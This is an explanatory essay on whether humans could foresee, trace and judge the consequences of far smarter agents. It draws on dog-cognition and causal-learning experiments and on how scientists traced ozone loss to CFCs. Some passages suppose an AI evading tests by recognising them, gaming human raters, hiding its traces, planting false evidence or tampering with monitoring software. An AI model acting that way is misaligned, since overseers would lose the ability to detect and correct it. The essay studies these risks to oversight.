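# Can humans understand the consequences of actions by far more intelligent agents?

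## What would it mean to understand a smarter agent's actions?

A dog chews a shoe, and an hour later its owner comes home and scolds it. People commonly believe that the dog cannot connect the scolding with the shoe.

People who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) often compare humans to the dog. A far more intelligent agent would act, and its actions would affect us, but we would see the connection no better than the dog does. We can learn from experiments what dogs understand, but whether humans would be in the same position depends a good deal on what one means by understanding.

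An agent, in the loose sense used in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), is anything that pursues objectives using a model of the world. A traveller who books a flight, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack is an agent, and a computer program might be one too. A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence gap is any difference in ability between two agents, whether in speed, knowledge or the concepts each can form.

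### Four tasks

A person who claims to understand what an agent does may be claiming any of four abilities:

1. to foresee the agent's action;
2. to foresee the outcome of that action;
3. to trace an outcome back to the action afterwards;
4. to judge whether the outcome is good or bad for the people it affects.

These come apart in quite ordinary life. Take a man whose appendix a surgeon is about to remove. He could not say where she will cut, or what she will do if she finds an abscess, so he cannot foresee her actions. Yet he foresees the outcome fairly well: the pain will go and he will be home within days. He knows no anatomy. He relies on the surgeon's record and on his knowledge of what she is trying to achieve. (Writers on AI call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.)

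Suppose that a year later he wakes with cramps and vomiting. Scar tissue from the operation has kinked his bowel, as it does in a minority of patients, but he blames last night's fish. He has failed to trace the outcome to the action, which is the same failure people attribute to the dog. He would have made this mistake even if the surgeon had described every cut beforehand and he had foreseen her actions perfectly.

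Judging an outcome fully is hard because it requires comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened. The patient is the best authority on whether he is in pain, but a poor one on whether the operation was the right choice. Some people with appendicitis recover on antibiotics alone, and he will never find out how he would have fared without surgery. He lacks the knowledge needed to make the comparison, and the surgeon has only part of it.

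The scolded dog is a narrower example than its popularity suggests. The dog clearly finds the scolding unpleasant, so it can judge the outcome, at least in the way the patient can judge his pain, but it can't trace the scolding back to its cause. If a superintelligence left humans unable to foresee its actions but able to trace and judge their results, humans would be worse off than they are now, but they would not be in the dog's position.

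### Speed, knowledge and concepts

How badly a person does at the four tasks depends on what separates him from the agent. A gap in speed is the easiest to picture. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has more than a century to think for every hour that passes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. He called such a mind weakly superhuman because it differs from a human mind only in speed.

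The numbers have some basis. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reports that a neuron fires at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern processor can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. A processor cycle is not a thought, so we can't infer much from the ratio about how much faster a machine would reason, but it does show how much room there is for machines to be faster than brains.

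If an agent is only faster than people, they can understand its actions given enough time, because they could have taken each of its steps themselves. If the agent leaves a record, people can go through it at their own pace. The delay may not matter for tracing or judging an action, but it rules out foreseeing one, because the action is over before the forecast is ready. Nobody will read a century of reasoning for each hour of events, so in practice people would also need programs that search the record, or other fast machines that summarise it.

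The patient and the surgeon think at about the same speed. They differ in knowledge, and some years of medical school would close that gap. Arbital, a website that collected explanations of AI alignment, gives a harder example in its article *Advanced agent properties*. The article describes an agent as cognitively uncontainable when it has options that people would not think of, and as strongly uncontainable when people might not recognise its solution even if they were told about it in advance. For example, a reader in the 11th century with the complete blueprint of a modern air conditioner could not tell that the machine would cool a room.

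This reader lacks concepts as well as facts, including the concepts of a refrigerant and electric current. But there is no reason to think he was unable to form them. A child of his century, raised in ours, would presumably learn the physics at school. So the blueprint is a case of strong uncontainability that teaching could overcome. The reader fails because he has to recognise the device in advance, with no teacher and no air conditioner to switch on. Once it was running, he would soon notice that the room had cooled.

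A gap in the concepts that each party *can* form would be different in kind, and Vinge illustrated it with a dog. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of canine life would produce any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no, and added that the result might be different only if somebody first rewired the dog's mind. Bostrom makes a similar distinction. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his book on the subject, summarises his idea of a "quality superintelligence" as a mind that can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it need not be better or faster at the things humans can do. The guide compares this to the difference between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular mental capacity.

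Neither time nor teaching would close a conceptual gap of this sort, though tools might help up to a point. A dog can learn to avoid an electric fence without understanding electricity, and humans could perhaps benefit in the same way from instruments and rules whose basis they could not grasp. Whether humans face such a gap is disputed. Vinge's thought experiment about a sped-up dog shows that speed alone need not give it new concepts, but leaves open whether human minds have a comparable limit.

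One kind of gap can also lead to another. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks any form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A mind that was only faster than ours could use its extra time to study or to design a better mind. So even if more time would let humans close a gap today, it may not be enough by the time they try.

### Where the animals come from

Writers have compared humans to other animals besides dogs, and those who introduced these comparisons were mostly not discussing understanding. Vinge's essay also mentions rabbits, robins and chimpanzees, and his argument there was about whether a smarter machine would serve humans. He was answering the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described an "ultraintelligent machine" as the last invention that humanity need ever make, provided the machine was docile. Vinge replied that such a machine would not be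 humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the fate of humankind once a superintelligent machine exists to the fate of gorillas, which now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In his account, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and it is questionable whether this was good for the gorillas. He concludes, in a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow."

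The writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for strings of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans would then not be smarter than chimpanzees, but that conclusion would do little to help chimpanzees.

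The ant example comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, he asked readers to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. They would drown the ants without bearing them any malice. Hawking wanted to show that the danger comes from a machine's competence at pursuing goals that differ from ours, and doesn't require hatred.

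Apart from Vinge's dog, then, all these animals illustrate power or indifference. Lacking power over an agent is different from failing to understand it. A gorilla that understood logging perfectly would still lose its forest, and a surgeon can treat a patient well even if the patient understands little of what the surgeon does. So even if a smarter agent "would be to us as we are to gorillas", showing that "we could not understand what it did" requires a further argument.

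Even on power, the comparisons are weaker than they sound. Carlsmith, who shares the worry behind them, calls the chimpanzee version suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology must account for a good part of human dominance. Most important, in his view, humans will control many aspects of how they build AI systems, whereas chimpanzees did not deliberately steer human evolution. How useful that control is depends on whether people can tell what kind of systems they are building.

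### Why alignment depends on the answer

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. One common method is training by human feedback. In a typical version, people compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. People only have to recognise a good result when they see it, which is the fourth task, and don't have to foresee anything the system will do. Their part is therefore fairly easy as long as they can see the result.

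People often can't see the outcome of an answer when they rate it. They can tell at once whether a joke is funny, but if the answer is a plan for a company's pensions, the rater sees only a document whose outcome is thirty years away. To rate the plan properly, the rater must foresee that outcome, and to learn from it later, someone must trace a shortfall in the fund to a clause in the plan. Where people can do neither, training rewards plans that look good to them, and the system's makers have no signal to tell these from plans that are good. Russell points to something similar in social media, where he argues that algorithms that optimise for clicks have learned to manipulate users' preferences. The size of that effect is disputed, but users click on single items, so their clicks don't measure how a year of such items affects them.

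Engineers might be able to get around the weakness of human judges by looking inside the system. They make bridges and aircraft safe partly because they understand the physics involved and design each part accordingly. According to Carlsmith, with present AI systems they choose the architecture, size and training procedure, then have to experiment on the result to find out what it can do. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained models, aims to reduce that ignorance.

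Carlsmith does not think that success there would remove the basic difficulty. An agent far more capable than us might consider options no human would, and understand physical or social dynamics no human does. Even people who partly understood its mechanism might be unable to predict its behaviour. The surgeon example shows why this is plausible. A neurologist with a perfect map of her brain would know how her neurons pass signals to one another, but he would not know where she will cut unless he could also work out the surgery.

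He could make a copy of the brain, present it with the case and watch what it does, much as developers test a system before release. But tests can fail too, as in a story Carlsmith relates at second hand. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated, so he had his program measure each new mutant in a separate test environment and delete any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Ofria had full access to the program, and his organisms had practically no intelligence. If their behaviour could still get past him, access to an agent's mechanism hardly guarantees that a designer will catch one that can plan around the test.

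Still, Carlsmith claims only that it is plausible that the difficulty will last, writing that it "might well persist". His argument also applies mainly to the first of the four tasks. The neurologist who cannot predict where the surgeon will cut might still be able to tell from his map whether she intends to heal the patient or rob him, and for many purposes her intention is what we need to know.

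### The gap at present

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and no single number can measure how far existing systems are from one, because they outperform people in some fields and trail them in others. Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that AI ability varies too much between branches of thinking for any one scale to apply, so there will be no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. He contrasted a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan, with a chess program, which plans very well but cannot remember. That contrast is dated, since by late 2026 one general-purpose model does a fair amount of both, and so is his description of language systems as brittle and often parrot-like. His point about scales has held up better. AI's lead has been evident in chess since Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in Go at least since AlphaGo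 beat Ke Jie in 2017, yet any competent spectator can still tell who won. Russell also expected that by the time systems could match people across all branches, they would far exceed them in many, because of their speed, memory and capacity to take in data. If he is right, human judges will meet agents far beyond them in particular fields well before they meet one that is ahead in nearly everything, and some of those fields will have no clear result, like the final score of a game, to judge by.

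## What does a scolded dog fail to understand?

In a survey cited by Alexandra Horowitz, who studies dog cognition at Barnard College, 74% of 307 dog owners believed that their dogs felt guilt. A dog that felt guilty about chewing a shoe would have to remember chewing it and know that this was wrong. The owners' belief therefore contradicts the comparison with humans, which assumes that a dog cannot connect a scolding with the shoe it chewed an hour ago.

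The owners' main evidence is the "guilty look". In Science Focus' *Here's the real reason your dog gives that 'guilty look'*, Horowitz says the dog usually pulls its ears back or lowers its head, looks away slightly, and wags its tail low between its legs. Some owners photograph the look, add a sign listing the dog's offence, and share the picture online, a practice known as dog shaming.

### What produces the guilty look

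*Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (Horowitz, 2009) tested 14 pet dogs to find out whether the look comes from the deed or from the scolding. Each owner forbade the dog to take a treat and then left the room. While the owner was away, either the dog ate the treat or the experimenter removed it. The experimenter then told the owner what the dog had done, but this report was sometimes false, so some owners scolded dogs that had eaten nothing and others gave a friendly greeting to dogs that had eaten the treat. Horowitz filmed the dogs and looked for the behaviors that make up the guilty look.

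Dogs showed more of the "guilty look" when their owners scolded them than when their owners greeted them, whether or not the dogs had eaten the treat. Horowitz concluded that the look is best understood as fear of an angry owner.

Among the scolded dogs, those that had not eaten the treat showed a more intense guilty look than those that had. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced by the dogs’ action...?*, suggest that the dogs that had eaten it may have partly expected a scolding, while the others were surprised and so more frightened. If that is right, the dogs did connect the treat with the scolding, at least over the few minutes of a trial. The experiment had only 14 dogs, so this is only a hint. Still, the experiment discredits the look as a sign of guilt but does not prove that the dogs made no connection between the treat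 and the scolding.

Owners have a good reply to Horowitz. Many say that their dog comes to the door with its head down before they have found any damage or raised their voices, and fear of scolding cannot explain a look that comes before the scolding.

Hecht, Miklósi and Gácsi tested this claim in 2012 with 64 dogs. They asked returning owners to judge from the dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food, and the owners did better than chance. However, the researchers had let the dogs decide whether to eat, and each owner had already watched the dog in a baseline trial and scolded it if it ate. An owner who had seen her dog eat in that trial could have guessed correctly without looking at its greeting. When the researchers kept only the owners who were most likely to be relying on the greeting, the owners could no longer tell, and Hecht concludes that owners did not know from behaviour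 alone whether their dogs had eaten. But that analysis used only some of the dogs, and a smaller sample makes a real ability harder to detect.

Ostojić and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding for each dog whether it ate. They tested 96 dogs in Croatia, mostly at the owners' homes, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 24. Each owner put down a piece of ham, forbade the dog to take it and left. The experimenter then either let the dog eat the ham or removed it. For half the dogs in each condition, the experimenter also put out a fresh piece before the owner returned, so a dog that had eaten the ham might be standing near what looked like the same piece, untouched. The owner came back, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking to or touching it, and said whether they thought it had eaten the ham.

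| What happened to the ham | Ham in view when the owner returned | Owners who said the dog had eaten it |
|---|---|---|
| The dog ate it | Yes | 15 of 24 |
| The dog ate it | No | 11 of 24 |
| The experimenter removed it | Yes | 11 of 24 |
| The experimenter removed it | No | 15 of 24 |

None of these figures differs reliably from the 12 of 24 expected from guessing. In total, 26 of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the ham said their dog had eaten it, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not, so half of the 96 owners were right. Whether the ham was in view made no difference.

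The result counts against two explanations of the guilty look. The first is that dogs look guilty because of what they have done. If so, the owners of the dogs that ate should have noticed. The second is that dogs react to the evidence, whoever is responsible for it. A dog that has often met an angry owner in a room full of torn paper might learn that torn paper and an owner together mean trouble, and cringe even when a child tore the paper. If this explanation were right, the dogs with no ham in view should have looked guiltier to their owners, but they did not.

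With 48 dogs on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 20 percentage points. A missing slice of ham is also much harder to notice than a torn cushion, so dogs may still react to the kind of damage owners usually have in mind. Ostojić and colleagues add that the experimenter's presence may have interfered with the dogs' memory of the owner's order, since earlier experiments had found that dogs are more likely to forget or ignore a command after an interruption, such as another person coming in. When some dogs hesitated over the ham, the experimenter tapped the floor beside it to draw their attention, which the dogs could have taken as permission. A dog that had forgotten the rule, or thought somebody had lifted it, would have no reason to look guilty. The researchers therefore recommend repeating the test with a machine in place of the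 experimenter.

Owners may yet turn out to be right that some dogs look guilty before anyone scolds them, but this evidence does not justify treating the look as an admission of wrongdoing.

### How soon a punishment has to come

A dog could learn from a scolding without feeling guilt. It only has to repeat the scolded behavior less often afterwards. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning, mainly by giving rats electric shocks, for much longer than they have studied guilty looks.

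The longer the delay between an act and its punishment, the less the punishment suppresses the act. This delay-of-punishment gradient is the central finding about timing. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, a review of the field, reports that experimenters had found it in several kinds of apparatus, including runways and boxes with a lever. Distance in space also matters.

Solomon also describes how strong the effect can be when there is no gap. He and his colleagues raised puppies in the laboratory, swatted them with a newspaper when they ate horsemeat, and rewarded them for eating pellets. The puppies ate the pellets eagerly, but when they later had only horsemeat, they would, in his words, "starve themselves to death". These observations were preliminary, and Solomon used them to make a different point, that punishment works best when the animal has a rewarded alternative. Still, they show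 that a puppy can connect a punishment with a particular act firmly enough that hunger does not break the connection.

In 1968 Solomon ran another experiment with forbidden meat, this time with Turner and Lessac, and varied the delay before punishment by a few seconds. The puppies they punished at once resisted temptation longer than those they punished after a delay.

Short delays matter for rewards too. In a thesis at the University of Waikato, Lord (2011) trained dogs to touch a wand with their noses for dry food. Some dogs got the food at once and others two seconds later. The delay slowed learning in all three of her studies, and in some cases prevented it. Owners at dog-training clubs seem to act on this. Observers who timed them found that they praised their dogs on average 0.6 seconds after the dogs obeyed, and gave food after about one second.

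An hour is 1,800 times as long as Lord's delay. Experiments with rats make it doubtful, even over short gaps, that the dog has simply forgotten the shoe. Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, delayed shocks by up to 28 seconds and found that, for some rats, stronger shocks still had a steadily greater effect at each delay. The rats must have retained something of the act until the shock came.

In a more telling experiment, experimenters let rats choose between two bars and shocked them for pressing the one they preferred. Rats shocked 24 seconds after the press moved away from that bar much less than rats shocked at once. Another group had the same 24-second delay, but with a signal between the press and the shock. Those rats changed their behaviour about as much as if the shock had been immediate. Since both groups had the same delay, its length cannot be the whole explanation. The signal filled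 the gap with something connected to both the press and the shock.

### What animals remember

In 2016, Claudia Fugazza and her colleagues in Budapest tested dogs' memory more directly. They used dogs that had learned to imitate a person's action on the command "Do it!", then trained them to lie down after each demonstration instead. Once the dogs expected this, the researchers surprised them with the old command, either a minute or an hour after a demonstration. The dogs could still imitate the action after both delays, even though they had had no reason to memorise it. They did worse after an hour, and their performance declined faster than when they expected the test.

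That study tested memory of other people's actions, but the scolded dog needs to remember its own. In 2020 Fugazza and colleagues taught dogs a command to repeat whatever they had just done. The dogs could also repeat actions they had performed spontaneously when the command came unexpectedly, after delays ranging from seconds to an hour. These results are evidence against the common claim that dogs live entirely in the present. A dog may well have some memory of the shoe when its owner comes home.

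An animal can also learn from a consequence that arrives hours late. In 1964 Solomon remarked that nausea was easy to condition but nobody had yet tried it as a punishment. Two years later the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues published experiments in which rats drank sweetened water and some time later fell ill from a drug the experimenters had injected. The rats avoided the sweet taste from then on. Later experiments extended the interval to several hours, hundreds of times longer than the delays that weaken the effect of a shock.

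Garcia's explanation was that animals learn some associations more easily than others. He and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water that was also "bright" and "noisy", meaning that each lick set off a light and a click. Rats that became ill after drinking avoided the flavour but kept drinking plain water that came with the light and click. Rats that received a shock did the opposite. Animals tend to associate nausea with what they ate, and a rat has usually eaten only a few things in the past few hours, so there are few possible causes. This tendency probably evolved because poisons act slowly. Punishment by an angry owner has no comparable evolutionary history, and nothing suggests that dogs have a similar tendency to associate a raised voice with shoes.

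### The missing connection

After the chewing, the dog may sleep, drink some water, bark at the postman and run to the door before the owner gets home and scolds it. As far as the dog can tell, the scolding could be for any of these things, and the chewing is the least recent of them.

Solomon's review describes how what a cat learns from a shock depends on what happens immediately before and after it. If an experimenter shocks a cat while it is eating, the cat retreats and is slow to eat there again, and a few repetitions may lead it to starve. If the shock regularly comes just before food, the cat learns to treat it as a signal for food and may start eating within five seconds. The strength of the shock and the amount of food can be identical in both cases.

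A late scolding comes right after the owner returns and the dog greets them, so we would expect the dog to learn something about owners or doors. Experimenters in the 1960s found signs of such learning when they measured dogs' heart rates as people entered a room. Heart rates rose most for a person the dog associated with shocks and least for one it associated with petting. A dog that cringes when its owner comes home may understand its owner's temper well without understanding that the scolding is about the shoes.

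Holding up the chewed shoe would narrow down what the scolding is about, but the chewing itself is already over. The dog could reasonably learn to fear the shoe, or the owner with a shoe in her hand, and still chew the next pair when it is alone. Fugazza's command worked because the dogs had spent a long time learning that it referred to their own last action. A scolded dog has had no such training, and it cannot ask what the scolding refers to.

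The dog's failure is therefore probably narrower than the popular account suggests. It certainly notices the scolding and may remember the deed, but it has no way to link the scolding to that deed rather than to the other things it has done since. Of the four tasks, it fails at tracing, more because it lacks this link than because it has forgotten the deed.

"Probably" is needed because none of these researchers tested the proverb itself by scolding dogs an hour after they chewed a shoe, leaving them alone with another and counting how many chewed it. The conclusion is inferred from punishments and rewards that lost their effect when delayed by seconds, and from memory tests that dogs passed after an hour. These results fit together well if dogs remember the deed but don't link it to the scolding. However, a dog's memory might also be good enough to answer a trained command but too weak to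 support learning from punishment.

### The owner's mistake

The owner is far more intelligent than the dog. She remembers the shoe, knows why she is angry, and has usually lived with the dog for years. She still misreads its lowered head as an admission of guilt, even though the dogs in Horowitz's study also lowered their heads to angry owners when they had done nothing wrong.

Ordinary experience does not correct the owner either. If the dog cringes when she scolds it, she concludes that it has understood, and she will scold it again next time. If it chews another shoe, she can blame defiance, since she believes it knew that this was wrong, and the dog cannot tell her otherwise. Even the owners who judged correctly in the 2012 experiment could have misread their dogs' faces. Perhaps they relied on the dogs' past behavior, much as a patient can trust a surgeon's record without following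 the operation.

Experimenters exposed the owners' error by removing ham behind the owners' backs and lying to them about treats. Intelligence alone had not been enough to expose it. A far smarter agent might run such experiments on people, or it might assume, as owners do, that a creature that reacts to a consequence understands the reason for it.

The owner also controls most of what would help the dog understand. The puppies in Solomon's laboratory learned what the swat with a newspaper was for because it came as they ate, and the rats coped with a 24-second delay once the experimenters added a signal during it. A dog that can't connect a scolding to the shoe it chewed has an owner who came home too late to make the connection clear.

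## Where does the comparison between dogs and humans break down?

Humans can also fail to connect an act with its effect when the two are only a few seconds apart. In 1989 the psychologists Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge how strongly pressing a computer's space bar made a triangle on the screen flash. Each press had a 75% chance of producing a flash, and the triangle never flashed without a press. The delay between press and flash ranged from zero to 16 seconds. A two-second delay lowered the average rating of the space bar from 73 to 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Buehner's 2002 doctoral thesis, *Delay and Knowledge Mediation in Human Causal Reasoning*. At longer delays, people rated it no higher than in sessions where pressing had no effect.

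Another psychologist, Reed, later filled the gap between press and flash with a row of Xs on the screen. People then judged the delayed connection better, although the instructions never mentioned the Xs. The rats in the last section similarly coped with a 24-second delay once a signal filled it.

These people had one advantage over the scolded dog, because the experimenters had told them which action might be the cause. But they didn't know when the flash should come. Shanks and his colleagues suspected that people took "causes" to mean "causes immediately" because they were used to computers that respond at once.

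### Knowing that there is a delay

Buehner, supervised by the psychologist Jon May, tested that suspicion by repeating the task with a four-second delay. He told about half the participants that the flash might come late and let them try a delayed triangle five times first. Delay lowered this group's ratings less than the others'.

The experiment shared a flaw with the original. A press made during the four-second wait could not produce a flash, so people who pressed often saw most of their presses fail. On average, only about half the presses worked in the delayed sessions, when three quarters should have. Low ratings were therefore partly an accurate report of what people had seen. In a second experiment, with 47 people, Buehner let presses during the wait produce flashes too. Delay still clearly lowered the ratings of people who knew nothing about it, while the drop among those who knew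 fell just short of statistical significance. Because the result was so close, it is safer to conclude that knowing about a delay reduces its effect than that it removes it. In *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality*, Buehner and May (2003) also expected only a reduction, with delays still generally hindering people who know about them.

Ordinary knowledge of the world can have the same effect as an instruction. Buehner gave 124 people a task with one of two stories. Some clicked a switch to light a bulb, and others fired shells from a grenade launcher into a distant training range. With a five-second delay, the switch got an average rating of 17.8 and the launcher 47.6, presumably because people know that a shell has to travel. But most individual ratings of the launcher were close to zero or close to 100. In an earlier experiment, 18 students worked through both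 stories, and the story made no difference, perhaps because they noticed that the two programs behaved identically.

A later experiment by Buehner and McGregor, described in Zhang and Rottman's *Causal Learning With Delays Up to 21 Hours* (2021), gives better support. People released a ball into a chute, and a light came on when it reached the end. When the chute sloped gently, people expected a longer delay, so they rated the connection higher if the light came on after that delay than if it came on too early.

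Zhang and Rottman (2023) extended the delay to hours in their own experiment. They asked 200 people to imagine taking a medicine. Once a day for 16 days, participants learned through their phones whether they had taken it that day, and then, either straight away or about 3, 9 or 21 hours later depending on their group, whether they had pain. For half of them the medicine seemed to do harm, with pain on six of the eight days with medicine and two of the eight days without. For the other half, these figures were reversed. Longer delays made people's predictions worse during the second half of the study, but by the end all four groups judged the medicine's effect about equally accurately.

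These people knew what the cause might be and when they would learn of the effect. Zhang and Rottman point out that with only one candidate cause, people could ignore everything else that happened to them during the day, and that real life is rarely this simple. Without either piece of information, a person would be in the dog's position, seeing an effect that anything earlier in the day might have caused. So humans' advantage over dogs comes less from a longer memory than from having hypotheses about what causes what, and after how long.

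A hypothesis can also be wrong. In Buehner's example of food poisoning, a person sensibly suspects chicken eaten 12 hours ago over chicken eaten one hour ago, because salmonella usually takes 12 to 24 hours to produce symptoms. The surgical patient from the first section reasoned the same way when he woke with cramps and blamed the previous night's fish. The timing was plausible, but the cramps were caused by an operation he'd had a year earlier.

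### Where hypotheses come from

People can tell each other which action led to a consequence. If a man comes home to a furious wife, she can explain that he left the gate open that morning and the neighbour's goat ate her beans. She could identify the act just as well if it had happened months earlier. He can ask what she means, or tell her that the postman left the gate open. The dogs that learned to repeat their own last action on command had something like a single word for referring to past actions, and they needed long training to learn it.

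The patient has reached the limit of what he knows, but he will go to a hospital if the cramps continue. A doctor will ask whether he has ever had abdominal surgery. If he forgets to mention it, his medical records will show it, and a scan can show where the bowel has kinked. The doctor asks about surgery because earlier doctors operated on other people with the same cramps, found scar tissue and wrote it down. The doctor can use what they learned without having to rediscover it, even if the patient doesn't understand it.

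People tend to remember what seemed important at the time, but a good written record also contains details that nobody yet had a reason to care about. Someone who thinks of a hypothesis thirty years later can check it against that record.

### How chemists traced the loss of ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as refrigerator coolants, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans. They do not burn, are not very poisonous, and react with almost nothing. A person would not notice CFCs leaking from a refrigerator or the thinning of the ozone layer that they cause. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so the main effect of losing some of it would be extra skin cancers, decades later, mixed in with those that would have occurred anyway.

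In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of a CFC in the air while sailing from Britain towards Antarctica. He used a detector he had invented, which could register a few dozen molecules of the gas among a trillion molecules of air. He published his view that the gas was harmless at such levels.

The chemist Sherwood Rowland heard about the measurements and wondered where the gas would end up. He and Mario Molina published their answer in 1974. Rain does not wash CFCs out of the air and nothing near the ground breaks them down, so over many years they drift upwards, until they are high enough for strong ultraviolet light to split off a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

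Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine atom. The chlorine atom can then repeat both reactions, and may destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before a different reaction removes it from the cycle.

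Molina and Rowland had named a cause, a mechanism and a timescale before anyone had seen the effect. The dog starts with an effect and doesn't know what to look for.

The effect turned up in a place they had not predicted. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had ozone readings from Halley Bay in Antarctica that went back to the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. In 1985 the three reported that the amount of ozone overhead each October had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also been passing over the region, but the software that processed its data flagged such low readings as probable errors.

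The readings showed that ozone was disappearing, but not why. Some scientists thought that changing winds were bringing up air that contained little ozone, and others blamed the sun's activity. The two reactions above were too slow to explain such a large loss in the Antarctic spring. In 1986, Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that icy clouds sped up the loss by helping to release the chlorine. The following year, researchers flew a converted spy plane from Chile into the ozone hole and found that chlorine monoxide rose steeply just where ozone fell. Only the chlorine theory had predicted this. That September, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the end of almost all CFC production.

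People traced a consequence that none of them could perceive back to an act more than forty years old, whereas a dog cannot connect a consequence to a shoe it chewed an hour earlier. But no one person made the connection alone. Lovelock had the detector but drew the wrong conclusion from his readings. Molina and Rowland had the chemistry but did not expect an ozone hole over Antarctica. Farman's team needed measurements that other people had begun.

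### If the cause had been hiding

Chlorine leaves the same traces whether or not anyone is looking for them. A far more intelligent agent might hide the traces of its actions, and it is easy to deceive people about causes.

Buehner describes a 1976 experiment in which Mendelson and Shultz showed children aged about four to seven a box with two holes in the top and a second box with a bell in it. The experimenter dropped a marble into hole A and, five seconds later, rang the bell with a hidden foot switch. The bell didn't ring when a marble went into hole B alone, but on some trials the experimenter dropped one there just before the bell was due. The children mostly chose B as the cause when the boxes were separate, but tended to choose A when a rubber tube joined them, since a marble would need time to roll down the tube.

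Buehner objects that the children could choose only between A and B, so some may have suspected a trick and had no way to say so. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a study of children, but the tube matters more here. It gave the children a hypothesis with a sensible mechanism and the right delay, which is what helped Buehner's adults, and it led the children to a false answer. An agent that understood how people look for causes could plant misleading evidence of the same kind.

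People have also tried to hide emissions of CFCs. Production of one of them, CFC-11, should have stopped worldwide by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount in the air had been falling too slowly since about 2012, so somebody was probably still making it. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the extra emissions to eastern China. The producers had evaded inspectors on the ground, but the wind carried the gas to instruments in other countries that they couldn't control.

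This is somewhat encouraging, because concealment failed once the act left a physical trace that the culprits could not erase and that someone else was measuring. But the stations located the source only because they were downwind of it, and there were too few elsewhere to account for the other half. A smarter culprit would know where the stations were. It might also choose effects that look like ordinary variation or, if it could reach the instruments' software, alter the readings.

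Harm can also happen too fast for people to trace it in time. More than forty years passed between the first use of CFCs and the hypothesis that they destroy ozone, then another eleven before anyone reported the hole. Some of that time was unavoidable, because the gas rises slowly and the damage had to grow large enough to measure. People were also lucky that the damage grew slowly. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have used bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs, and he thought there could then have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, before chemists were ready for it. If an agent did irreversible harm within a week, people could trace it only afterwards, when tracing it would be of little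 use.

The choice of this case is also biased, because we know about the consequences that people managed to trace and cannot count the ones they missed.

### Ants and communication

If language makes so much of the difference, a superintelligence could presumably tell us what it had done. Katja Grace (2023) of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a related argument about trade. She begins with a common exchange in which one person says that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them, and another answers, "We don't trade with ants." The second person assumes that ants are too weak and stupid to have anything we want.

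Grace thinks this is wrong about ants. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they eat sugar, so she allows $5 a day for wages. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, which is more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. The ants would therefore sweep the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners in America charge about $35 an hour.

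She thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, whereas an AI will be able to tell us both. She answers the objection that an AI's concepts will be too far above ours by saying that trade needs very few of them. Both sides would gain if we could tell ants just that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house.

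Her point also applies to the scolded dog. Explaining the scolding requires conveying which act it was for, but not everything that makes shoes valuable. Similarly, a superintelligence might tell people that its trade in May caused a bank to fail, even if they could not follow why it made the trade.

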